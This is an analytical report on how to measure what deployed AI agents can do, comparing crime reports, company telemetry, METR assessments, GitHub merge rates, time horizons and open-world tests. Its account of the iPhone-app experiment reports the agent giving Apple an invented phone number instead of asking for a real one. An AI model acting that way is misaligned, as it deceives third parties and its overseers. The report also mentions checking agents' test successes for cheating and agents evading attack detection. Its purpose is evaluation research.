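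Agents can carry out many more attacks than public reports show. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 break-ins in a year and 5% succeed. If victims report 40% of the 500 successes, and investigators attribute 5% of those reports to agents, the public record will show ten cases.

Now suppose that agencies publish a guide to recognising agents, and the share attributed rises to 50%. The record will then contain 100 cases, even though the agents have not improved. The FBI's November and December notices are such guides, so they will account for part of any later rise in attributed cases.

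The number of recorded attacks can also fall as agents improve, if the agents get better at avoiding detection. The NCSC says current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be. The attacks agencies have seen so far are probably the clumsier ones.

Many victims also have reasons not to report the crime, such as shame or fear of losing customers. The reports that are filed can understate losses. The FBI's 16 ransomware complaints that mention AI list total losses of zero dollars, but its ransomware figures exclude lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims give no figure.

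Delay hides recent progress too. The FBI published its 2025 figures in spring 2026, so they describe none of the attacks that its later warnings covered. Agency statements come out sooner than annual figures but still lag behind attacks. On 3 November, British officials said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. The two statements may concern different attacks, since the later one was about familiar weaknesses. But anyone who concluded from the first that attackers weren't yet using agents much would have been wrong.

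Criminals may not use an agent even when it could do the job. They may lack access to the best models, have cheaper human labour or already make enough money. Controlled tests can therefore reveal abilities before crime reports do. In the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the post followed a test in which two models solved the hardest hacking exercise the UK AI Security Institute had built.

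### Rating

Crime reports are better than benchmarks for showing that criminals have begun to use agents against real organisations, but worse for estimating how often agents succeed, because nobody counts the failed attacks. An agency warning that describes what agents did is more informative than a rise in total complaints or breaches. A threat report is more convincing when outsiders can check its technical evidence.

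| Field | Crime complaints | Breach notifications | Agency warnings | AI companies' threat reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal tracks | Effect, mostly of fraud, with or without AI | Effect of intrusions, with or without AI | Adoption of agents by attackers, with some evidence of deployed capability | Misuse of one company's models, sometimes at the upper bound |
| Direction of bias | Level of AI use probably too low, because victims miss it; trend too steep as more victims mention it | Level unusable as a measure of AI; trend too steep when one attack leads to many reports | Level rarely stated; trend too flat if agents become harder to detect | Level too low, because companies can't see other models; trend too flat as criminals switch to open models |
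| Delay | About 3 to 15 months | Weeks after discovery, which may come long after the attack | Two to three months | About two months in Anthropic's case |
| Ease of gaming | Hard to inflate losses on a large scale; easy to mislabel a mention of AI as proof | Hard, because companies have a legal duty to report | Moderately hard, though outsiders can't check classified evidence | Cheap: the company chooses the cases and holds the evidence |

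## Reading usage data from AI companies and outside counts

A company that runs an agent on its own servers sees every attempt, including the failures, so its records could supply the total number of attempts, which bounty payouts and crime reports lack. But companies publish only a small selection of this data, and most of what they publish describes how people use agents rather than how often the agents succeed. Outsiders can count some agent activity themselves, such as the code changes that agents propose to public projects.

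### What a company can measure

Companies get these figures from telemetry, the records a product automatically collects about its own use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much the detail available depends on the product. Claude Code is Anthropic's own coding agent, so the company can follow a whole session. It can time each turn, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. It can also see whether users approve each action or let the agent act without approval.

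Other companies build agents on Anthropic's models through its API, which lets their software send requests to the models. Anthropic can see individual tool calls in this traffic, such as a request to run a program or send a message, but can't reliably group them into sessions. It also can't tell whether a person later reviews the work, or whether a financial trade the model ordered took place.

Coding's share of agent use can change a great deal depending on whether you count tool calls or tasks. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the roughly one million API tool calls that Anthropic sampled, but coding agents tend to make many calls per task. If a coding task takes ten times as many calls as any other task, coding would account for half of the calls but only about 9% of the tasks.

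### How a model sorts private conversations

To protect privacy, Anthropic has Claude read the transcripts and answer set questions about them, and its researchers study the totals. In January, Anthropic (2026) used this method in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The questions covered how difficult the task was, how much independence the user gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal.

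A model that sorts conversations makes mistakes, and they matter most for rare kinds of use. If *p* is the true share of sessions of some kind, *s* the share of those that the model recognises, and *f* the share of other sessions that it wrongly includes, then:

reported share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Say that 2% of sessions run almost without supervision, and that the model recognises 90% of them but also wrongly includes 3% of the rest. It will report 4.7%, more than twice the true share. If the true share then doubles to 4%, the reported share will rise to only 6.5%. The same errors that inflate the level therefore hide most of the growth. A company that published *s* and *f* would let readers correct for this:

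*p* = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Anthropic checks its classifications against internal data where it can, but its privacy rules prevent it from inspecting the customer conversations by hand.

### What the Economic Index adds

Earlier reports in the series each drew on seven days of conversations. In June, Anthropic (2026) began sampling some conversations every day instead, and the daily data show how misleading a single week can be. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use of Claude's chat and office products rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

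The most useful part of the June report compares Anthropic's products. A Claude model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decided by itself. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chat and Cowork, another Anthropic agent. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. For example, someone writing a blog post in chat or Cowork typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

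Claude Code users are more likely to use Anthropic's strongest models, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among conversations with the mid-sized Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. So Anthropic's average autonomy score could rise because customers moved from chat to Claude Code, even if the models didn't improve.

### Do longer unattended runs mean better agents?

Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth reflects a very small share of use.

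Better models are one explanation for the longer runs, since an agent that gets stuck after ten minutes can't make use of 45. Another is that users trust the agent more as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step.

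By default, Claude Code asks for approval of every action, so some of the increase with experience may only reflect people eventually changing a setting they find annoying. Runs could suddenly get longer if Anthropic changed the default. They would also get longer if the agent asked fewer questions, because a question ends the turn.

The best evidence that new users affect the figure is that the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February. If one turn in 1,000 lasts over 45 minutes, and newcomers then double the number of turns without adding any that long, only one in 2,000 will last over 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile falls even though the agent and its original users haven't changed. Anthropic suggests that the tasks changed too, as people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work assignments.

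A long run can even be a bad sign. Anthropic examined 500,000 interruptions and found that 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A faster model would finish the same work in shorter runs.

Anthropic argues that capability can't be the only cause of longer runs, because run length rose smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since users may take weeks to adopt a new model and learn which tasks they can leave to it.

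Anthropic's internal data are better evidence of improvement. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees' growing trust in Claude Code would explain why they intervened less, but not why it succeeded more often. But employees may also have become better at giving instructions, and they are not typical customers.

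Anthropic also compares its longest turns, about 42 minutes at the time, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. It concludes that people give models less independence than the models can handle. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because METR's figure is how long the work would take a person and Anthropic's is how long the agent ran. Both figures would be consistent with an agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes.

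Longer runs are good evidence that people delegate more, but weak evidence of how much agents have improved. To separate the two effects, a company could randomly switch the same users between the old and new models, then compare how long the runs last and how often they succeed.

### When a company says that AI writes most of its code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

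An agent can write a very high share of the code without replacing any human coding. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and the agent's work brings the daily total from 100 to 800, the agent has written 87.5% of the lines.

Anthropic's two figures also seem slightly inconsistent. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of eight times as much code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the old total, so people would be writing more code by hand than before. Yet one employee quoted in the same article hadn't written any code for about five months. Claude's share was probably well above 80%, unless the two figures count different code.

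An agent's share of the lines also differs from its share of the work because some lines are much harder to write than others. A change to the bank's payment program might include 800 lines of routine tests, which would take a programmer eight hours, and 200 lines that determine who gets a refund, which would take 20. Working out what the bank wants and checking the result would take another 12 hours. An agent that writes only the tests has written 80% of the lines but done 20% of the work.

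Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated by how much. Kwa (2026) starts with a standard economic model:

gain in a researcher's output = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). The gain is much less than eightfold because, in this model, AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work, such as deciding which experiments to run. The estimate barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for that other work.

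The estimate changes more if AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the middle estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than critical code, which gave a gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times. People also have agents write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching other agents work. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5 times, though some colleagues disagree.

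Staff opinion is a weaker guide. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing around four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's February risk report relied on a different staff survey, which METR (2026) judged to provide little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and question framing.

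Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's success rate on the company's most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. The 76% figure could easily be too high, since users don't correct mistakes they miss, and an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index gave one agent nearly three times the score human evaluators gave it. The rise is more convincing, because a judge that was equally lenient throughout would not produce it unless the tasks became easier.

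### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR has examined some of the evidence that companies normally keep private. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup is an effect of using agents and only indirectly measures what they can do.

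METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including unreleased internal models makes that argument hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up on a combined benchmark index from about 1.7 to 1.9.

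METR also saw Anthropic's records of training compute, the computing power used to train models, and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

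Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private views. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers the impression of a much smaller speedup than the data indicated.

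METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

As a condition of this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks among the missing material. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

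They can examine the benchmark index, but it is less conclusive. Depending on how METR analysed the scores, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion. Even so, METR's judgement deserves far more weight than a company's own announcement, because METR saw the hidden data and was free to say that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

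Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

### Counting agents' pull requests

Outsiders can see coding agents' work on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers can merge or reject. The AIDev dataset collects pull requests that agents opened, and researchers have studied 33,596 of them from popular projects in 2025. The merge rates below come from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). The bug-fix shares combine its totals with counts in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026).

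| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merge rate | Share that fix bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 18,004 | 82.6% | 20% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 1,005 | 65.2% | 27% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 271 | 59.0% | 25% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,595 | 53.8% | 26% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 2,139 | 43.0% | 40% |
| All five | 33,596 | 24,014 | 71.5% | 24% |

The overall rate of 71.5% mostly describes Codex. For the other four agents together, it is 51%.

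Codex's rate is nearly 40 points higher than Copilot's, but Codex was not necessarily that much better, because the two did different work. Bug fixes made up twice as large a share of Copilot's pull requests as of Codex's. Maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, which are usually easier to accept.

Giving Copilot the same mix of tasks as Codex could close at most about half of the gap between their rates. Copilot's rates by task type ranged from 27% for performance improvements to 63% for changes to a project's automatic testing. Even if it had worked only on its best type, it would have been about 20 points behind Codex's overall rate.

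Differences between projects and submitters may explain much of the rest. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 human and agent pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether a change got merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that the median decision took less than an hour for Codex's changes and 13 hours for Copilot's. Many of the Codex users may have been approving changes to their own projects.

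Some users may also throw away an agent's bad changes before opening a pull request, which raises its merge rate just as XBOW's staff review could raise its confirmed rate.

Comparing changes within the same projects removes some of these differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human-written ones from the same authors and projects.

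A merge is also only rough evidence that the agent did good work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes found that merging was a poor indicator of the quality of the code afterwards.

Rejection is also weak evidence of failure. Maintainers may abandon a review or already have another fix, and *Who Finishes the Job?* cites an estimate that only 35.7% of rejected changes showed a clear error by the agent. In the AIDev data, 21.6% of pull requests were closed without being merged and 6.9% were still open. If the estimate applies there, agents clearly failed in only about 8% of all pull requests.

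More recent figures reverse the order of Claude and Codex. In July 2026, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) put the probability of a merge at 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex. Claude's earlier rate is based on only 459 pull requests, but chance would normally move it by less than five points, so chance alone doesn't explain the 25-point difference between its earlier and later figures. The difference also doesn't measure Claude's improvement, because the later figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for when the work took place.

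Like freelance marketplace records, all these counts miss agents whose work appears under a person's name.

### Token volumes and web traffic

Routers such as OpenRouter can count the tokens that pass through them to different companies' models. Four things multiply to give the total:

tokens = users × tasks per user × attempts per task × tokens per attempt

None of these figures measures how often agents succeed. An agent that needs three attempts uses more tokens than one that succeeds on the first, so a better agent can lower the total. The kind of task affects token use even more. According to Anthropic's June figures, a work conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. One app conversation therefore uses about as many tokens as 15 explanations. If customers moved from asking questions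 to building apps, token volume could multiply without any new users or better results.

A router's data also covers only its own customers. If a large company stops using the router and buys directly from an AI developer, the company's tokens drop out of the count even though its agents are doing as much work as before. Token volumes are most useful for comparing models within one router, but even there a price cut can make a model more popular without making it better.

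Web traffic data has the same weakness. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises data from Human Security, a cybersecurity firm that recorded over a quadrillion interactions with its customers' websites in 2025. Traffic from agents that carry out tasks in a browser grew nearly 80-fold in a year but still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December. Nearly all the rest came from programs that collect training data or other information.

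Product and search pages accounted for 77% of the agents' visits. The remaining 23% went to account pages, logging in and completing purchases, in descending order, so purchases were at most about 8% of visits. Agents may often fail at the checkout, or people may use them to compare prices and then buy things themselves. Malicious programs disguise where they come from, so Human Security will have put some visits in the wrong group.

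### Where outside counts and company figures meet

Usage data from AI companies and outside counts both indicate that people are using agents much more. Anthropic's figures show that the number of Claude Code users doubled within about a month in early 2026. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic notes that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Other researchers can check the GitHub claim for public projects, but they can't check the user count.

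Anthropic's API data and Human Security's traffic data appear to conflict because each covers only part of what agents do. In Anthropic's data, software engineering dominates and online shopping accounts for no more than a few percent of tool calls. Human Security found that over 95% of AI-driven traffic was in retail, streaming and travel. It protects websites, so its data doesn't include an agent editing files on a programmer's computer.

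Anthropic's code figures can also be compared with METR's assessment. A company's research depends on compute as well as people, and Kwa cites a formula in which making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up the research about 1.8 times. If 80% of METR's estimated acceleration came from AI, AI alone would have sped up progress about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The match is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because Kwa's correction for longer code would cut the 1.8 to between 1.4 and 1.5, and METR's own range is wide.

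The success rates are the hardest to check. Claude Code's rate rose inside Anthropic, and its estimated merge rate on GitHub was higher in 2026 than in 2025, which suggests that agents improved. But outsiders can't repeat the internal measurement, and the tasks differ. Linking the two kinds of data would let researchers see which unattended runs led to code that a project kept. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* has begun to do this by combining Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records.

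### Rating

Company disclosures are better than benchmarks for learning what people trust agents to do, but worse for learning how well agents do it. A disclosure is much more useful when an outside evaluator has seen the underlying data, as METR did.

| Field | Company usage data | Company share-of-code claims |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal tracks | Adoption and delegation, with some evidence of deployed capability | Adoption of agents by one company's programmers |
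| Direction of bias | Level of success probably too high when a model is the judge; trend in run length unclear, because users, settings and tasks change | Level too high as a share of work; trend too steep if agents write longer or less useful code |
| Delay | About one to two months | Weeks to months |
| Ease of gaming | Cheap: the company chooses what to publish | Cheap: count more kinds of code, or let agents write more of it |

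Merge rates are the best evidence of capability among the outside counts, especially when they compare code changes within the same projects. Benchmarks are still better for ranking agents. Token and traffic counts measure only adoption.

| Field | Merge rate of agents' pull requests | Token and web-traffic counts |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal tracks | Deployed capability of agents and the people who submit their work | Adoption |
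| Direction of bias | Level unclear, because some merges get no review and some rejections aren't the agent's fault; trend unclear when the mix of tasks and projects changes | Level unusable as a measure of success; trend too steep when each task uses more tokens or page visits |
| Delay | Days for raw counts, months for careful studies | Days for a live router count, months or more for annual reports |
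| Ease of gaming | Moderately cheap: submit easy changes to friendly projects | Cheap: cut prices, or generate traffic that does nothing useful |

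## Checking field evidence against benchmark scores

Claude's merge rate on GitHub and its score on SWE-bench Verified can differ even if both are accurate, although both concern changes to open-source software. On GitHub, people choose which tasks to give the agent, and maintainers decide whether to merge the result. The benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks and scores the results with automatic tests. A useful comparison changes either the choice of tasks or the method of judging, but not both at once.

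### How to pair a score with a field outcome

Suppose the bank runs an agent on 100 old faults in its payment program, and 60 of the repairs pass the automatic tests. Its programmers then review the same 100 repairs and would accept 35. The repairs are the same, so the whole 25-point gap comes from how they were judged. Next, the bank gives the agent 100 new faults, and the same programmers accept 20 of the repairs. This further 15-point drop comes from the change in tasks. The new faults may be harder or less clearly described, or the model may have seen the old repairs in training.

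A field result and a benchmark score are best compared when they involve the same model, harness, budget, kind of task and period. Most quoted pairs don't meet this standard. BountyBench's detection score and a bounty platform's confirmed rate measure different things, and an MLE-bench medal is not equivalent to a Kaggle medal. The Remote Labor Index is a closer match to field work because people judge whole projects, but no client is waiting for the result.

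When a benchmark and field evidence cover similar tasks but disagree, the direction of the gap suggests where to look for the cause. If the benchmark score is high but the field results are poor, the benchmark usually leaves out part of the job. If the field results are better, the benchmark may have given the agent too small a budget or scored it incorrectly, or people in the field may have done some of the agent's work. If the tasks match only loosely, their differences alone may explain the disagreement.

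### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 60% has no obvious meaning outside its own benchmark. METR therefore expresses results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8)). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from test runs.
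2. It runs the agent on each task six times and checks suspicious successes for cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the length of a task to the agent's chance of success.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If the horizon is ten hours and *b* is 0.86, the agent has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 50-hour one.

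An agent with a ten-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people ten hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would only have helped with the last group.

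The people METR timed also didn't know the code beforehand. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A programmer who has maintained the bank's software for ten years might need much less time for the same job, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent can do two hours of her work.

### Where the time horizon stood in November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR's earlier *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold growth a year, and 131 days since 2023.

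METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The enlarged set of 228 had 31 longer tasks, but METR had measured human times for only five. In May, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

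The 12-hour and 27-hour figures should not be joined into one trend. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and nine months of doubling every 3.6 months would have turned 12 hours into 68, not 27. The old estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for agents than tasks of that length usually are.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the calculation included people's failed attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR assigned stronger people to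 the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Equal ratios between time horizons also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This matters more for the early part of METR's chart than for current models, because outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length.

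The 27-hour figure applies only to work whose results are easy to check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR saw improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but the 27-hour figure is not a sound basis for estimating how well an agent would choose a research project.

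### Experienced developers with and without AI

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 tested how AI affected the time developers took to complete tasks on software they already knew. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, recorded their screens and paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

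Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions, so they spent some of their time reading and discarding the rest.

The trial's result conflicts less with the benchmarks of the time than it first appears. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour, measured by how long tasks take newcomers, while the jobs in the trial took these experts about two hours on average. Based on METR's own measure, we would have expected an agent working alone to fail at most of them. It is more surprising that the developers kept using the tools when they didn't save time.

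The trial doesn't show how AI affects work by beginners, on small projects or in unfamiliar code. It also used tools from early 2025, which are now very old.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and 4% for the new recruits (15% shorter to 9% longer), but neither result rules out zero effect.

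Selection made even these estimates hard to trust. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how much time to count towards each task.

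Random assignment can't correct for jobs that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs. AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 600 minutes to 400, a saving of 33%. If she keeps four of the jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the total for the remaining six falls from 360 minutes to 320, and the measured saving is only 11%.

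METR concluded in February 2026 that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but that its data gave only weak evidence of how much, so it changed the design of the experiment. Developers' refusals to work without AI are good evidence that they had come to rely on it, but weaker evidence that it saved them time, because the developers in the first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

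### The same code, judged twice

METR's merge review is a cleaner comparison because the benchmark's tests and human maintainers judged the same agent-written code. Maintainers from three projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

Maintainers accepted 68% of human-written repairs, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68 to correct for the maintainers' strictness. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's repairs, for example, its corrected rate is 50% (0.34 / 0.68). The 24-point gap that remained depends on the assumption that maintainers are too strict with AI code and human code in the same proportion.

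The reviewers' objections included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and fixes that did not solve the problem. The last is an ordinary testing error that better tests could catch, but a reviewer's judgment that code will be hard to maintain is much more difficult to turn into a test.

The acceptance rate also seemed to rise more slowly than the test score, with a gap of about ten percentage points a year between their rates of improvement. METR considers this result only suggestive. If it holds for newer models, subtracting a fixed 24 points from their test scores would still leave those scores too high.

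However, a rejected repair may still be useful. Human contributors usually get comments and a chance to revise, which METR's agents did not. If the bank's programmer can tidy up a rejected repair in ten minutes, it may save her more than an hour. Estimating the agent's value to her therefore requires both a merge review, which shows whether its code is fit to merge without help, and a developer trial, which measures the time it saves.

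### Open-world evaluations as a middle course

Researchers can also give an agent one long, real task and study what it does in detail, which Kapoor and colleagues call an open-world evaluation. The agent usually deals with real websites, customers or organisations. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read its logs instead of relying on a single score. Unlike with most field signals, researchers know which agent was used and have a record of what people did.

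Kapoor and colleagues began their CRUX project with an iPhone app. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a Mac, email and developer accounts, and OpenClaw, a harness suited to long tasks. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a simple breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. Humans intervened five times, and only one of those interventions was avoidable.

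Checking Apple's review queue took all but about $25 of the $1,000. The logs show that the agent noticed how much it was spending on these checks and made them cheaper without being asked, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. They also show that it gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. A pass-or-fail score would not have recorded either behavior. The $1,000 excludes the researchers' preparation, which took about eight hours and another $50, including two practice runs that stopped before submission.

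Kapoor and colleagues themselves raise most of the objections to this method. Each test usually has a sample of one, and others can't reproduce it exactly. A single success shows that a task is possible but not how often the agent would succeed. Differences between runs can be larger than differences between agents, so the method can't rank agents reliably. Judging the result takes time and expertise, and reviewers may miss things in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Human help can make an agent look more independent than it was. Repeating the test a year later may be easier because the answer has since appeared online.

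The sample of one is the most serious of these problems for estimating deployed capability. An agent with only a 5% chance of publishing an app would still succeed on its first try one time in 20. Ten successes in ten runs would be far more informative, because an agent with less than a 74% chance of success per run would achieve that less than 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.049). Ten runs are affordable at $1,000 each, though Apple's reviewers might object to them.

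The test also left out a hard part of publishing software. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the agent never had to negotiate with them or rework a rejected app.

It has been unclear what other tests of this type were meant to measure. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude build a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Enthusiasts compared it with earlier agents' work, while critics compared it with what a professional compiler engineer would produce. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Claude handled systematic coding well but struggled with complex optimisation. The experiment is evidence of how long an agent can keep working productively, but it doesn't show that the product is ready for customers.

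### How much of real work the benchmarks cover

Even an accurate benchmark is a poor guide to work it doesn't include. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang et al., 2026) matched more than 72,000 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to 1,016 American occupations, then compared where the tasks were concentrated with where people work and earn money. The tasks were concentrated heavily in programming, which accounts for only a small share of employment.

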